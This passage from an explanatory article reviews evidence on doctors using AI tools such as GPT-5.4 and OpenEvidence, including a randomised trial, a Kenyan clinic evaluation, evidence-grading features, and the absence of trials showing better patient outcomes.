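Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US doctors. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Plans written with access to AI did better on the same weighted score than plans written without it.

Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some did not use it, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. They often left out good advice it had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 achieved. This suggests that the doctors' plans and the model's recommendations each included good advice that the other lacked.

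When doctors could choose any tool, they used OpenEvidence for 45 of 202 responses (22.3%) and other outside chatbots for 40 (19.8%). OpenEvidence (2026) presented this as proof of doctors' trust, but a difference of five responses could easily be chance. The trial also did not assign doctors to particular search tools, so it cannot show whether OpenEvidence improved their plans.

An evaluation in Kenyan primary care clinics followed doctors and other clinicians through almost 1,500 patient visits. Kucharski reports that 99% of the recommendations from a language-model assistant agreed with local guidelines, and that it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. The clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions to edit their records. When they acted on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one, so even a small share of bad advice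 can matter.

Both companies have added features to help doctors decide what to trust. Doximity asks specialists to review a sample of its AI answers. OpenEvidence gives each answer a letter grade for the strength of the evidence it cites. The kidney patient's doctor could learn from the grade that a dose is based on one small trial, but not whether the answer reported that trial correctly or whether the search missed a larger one.

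No trial has yet shown that any of these search tools improves patients' health. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor and co-author of the NOHARM study, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than randomised trials can finish. Nadler and Oermann favour using existing records to compare patients whose doctors have a tool with patients whose doctors don't, or patients at hospitals that happened to adopt different tools. Such a study could count deaths, medical errors and return visits to hospital. Hospitals that choose different tools may also differ in their patients and staffing, so researchers would have to separate those effects from the tool's.
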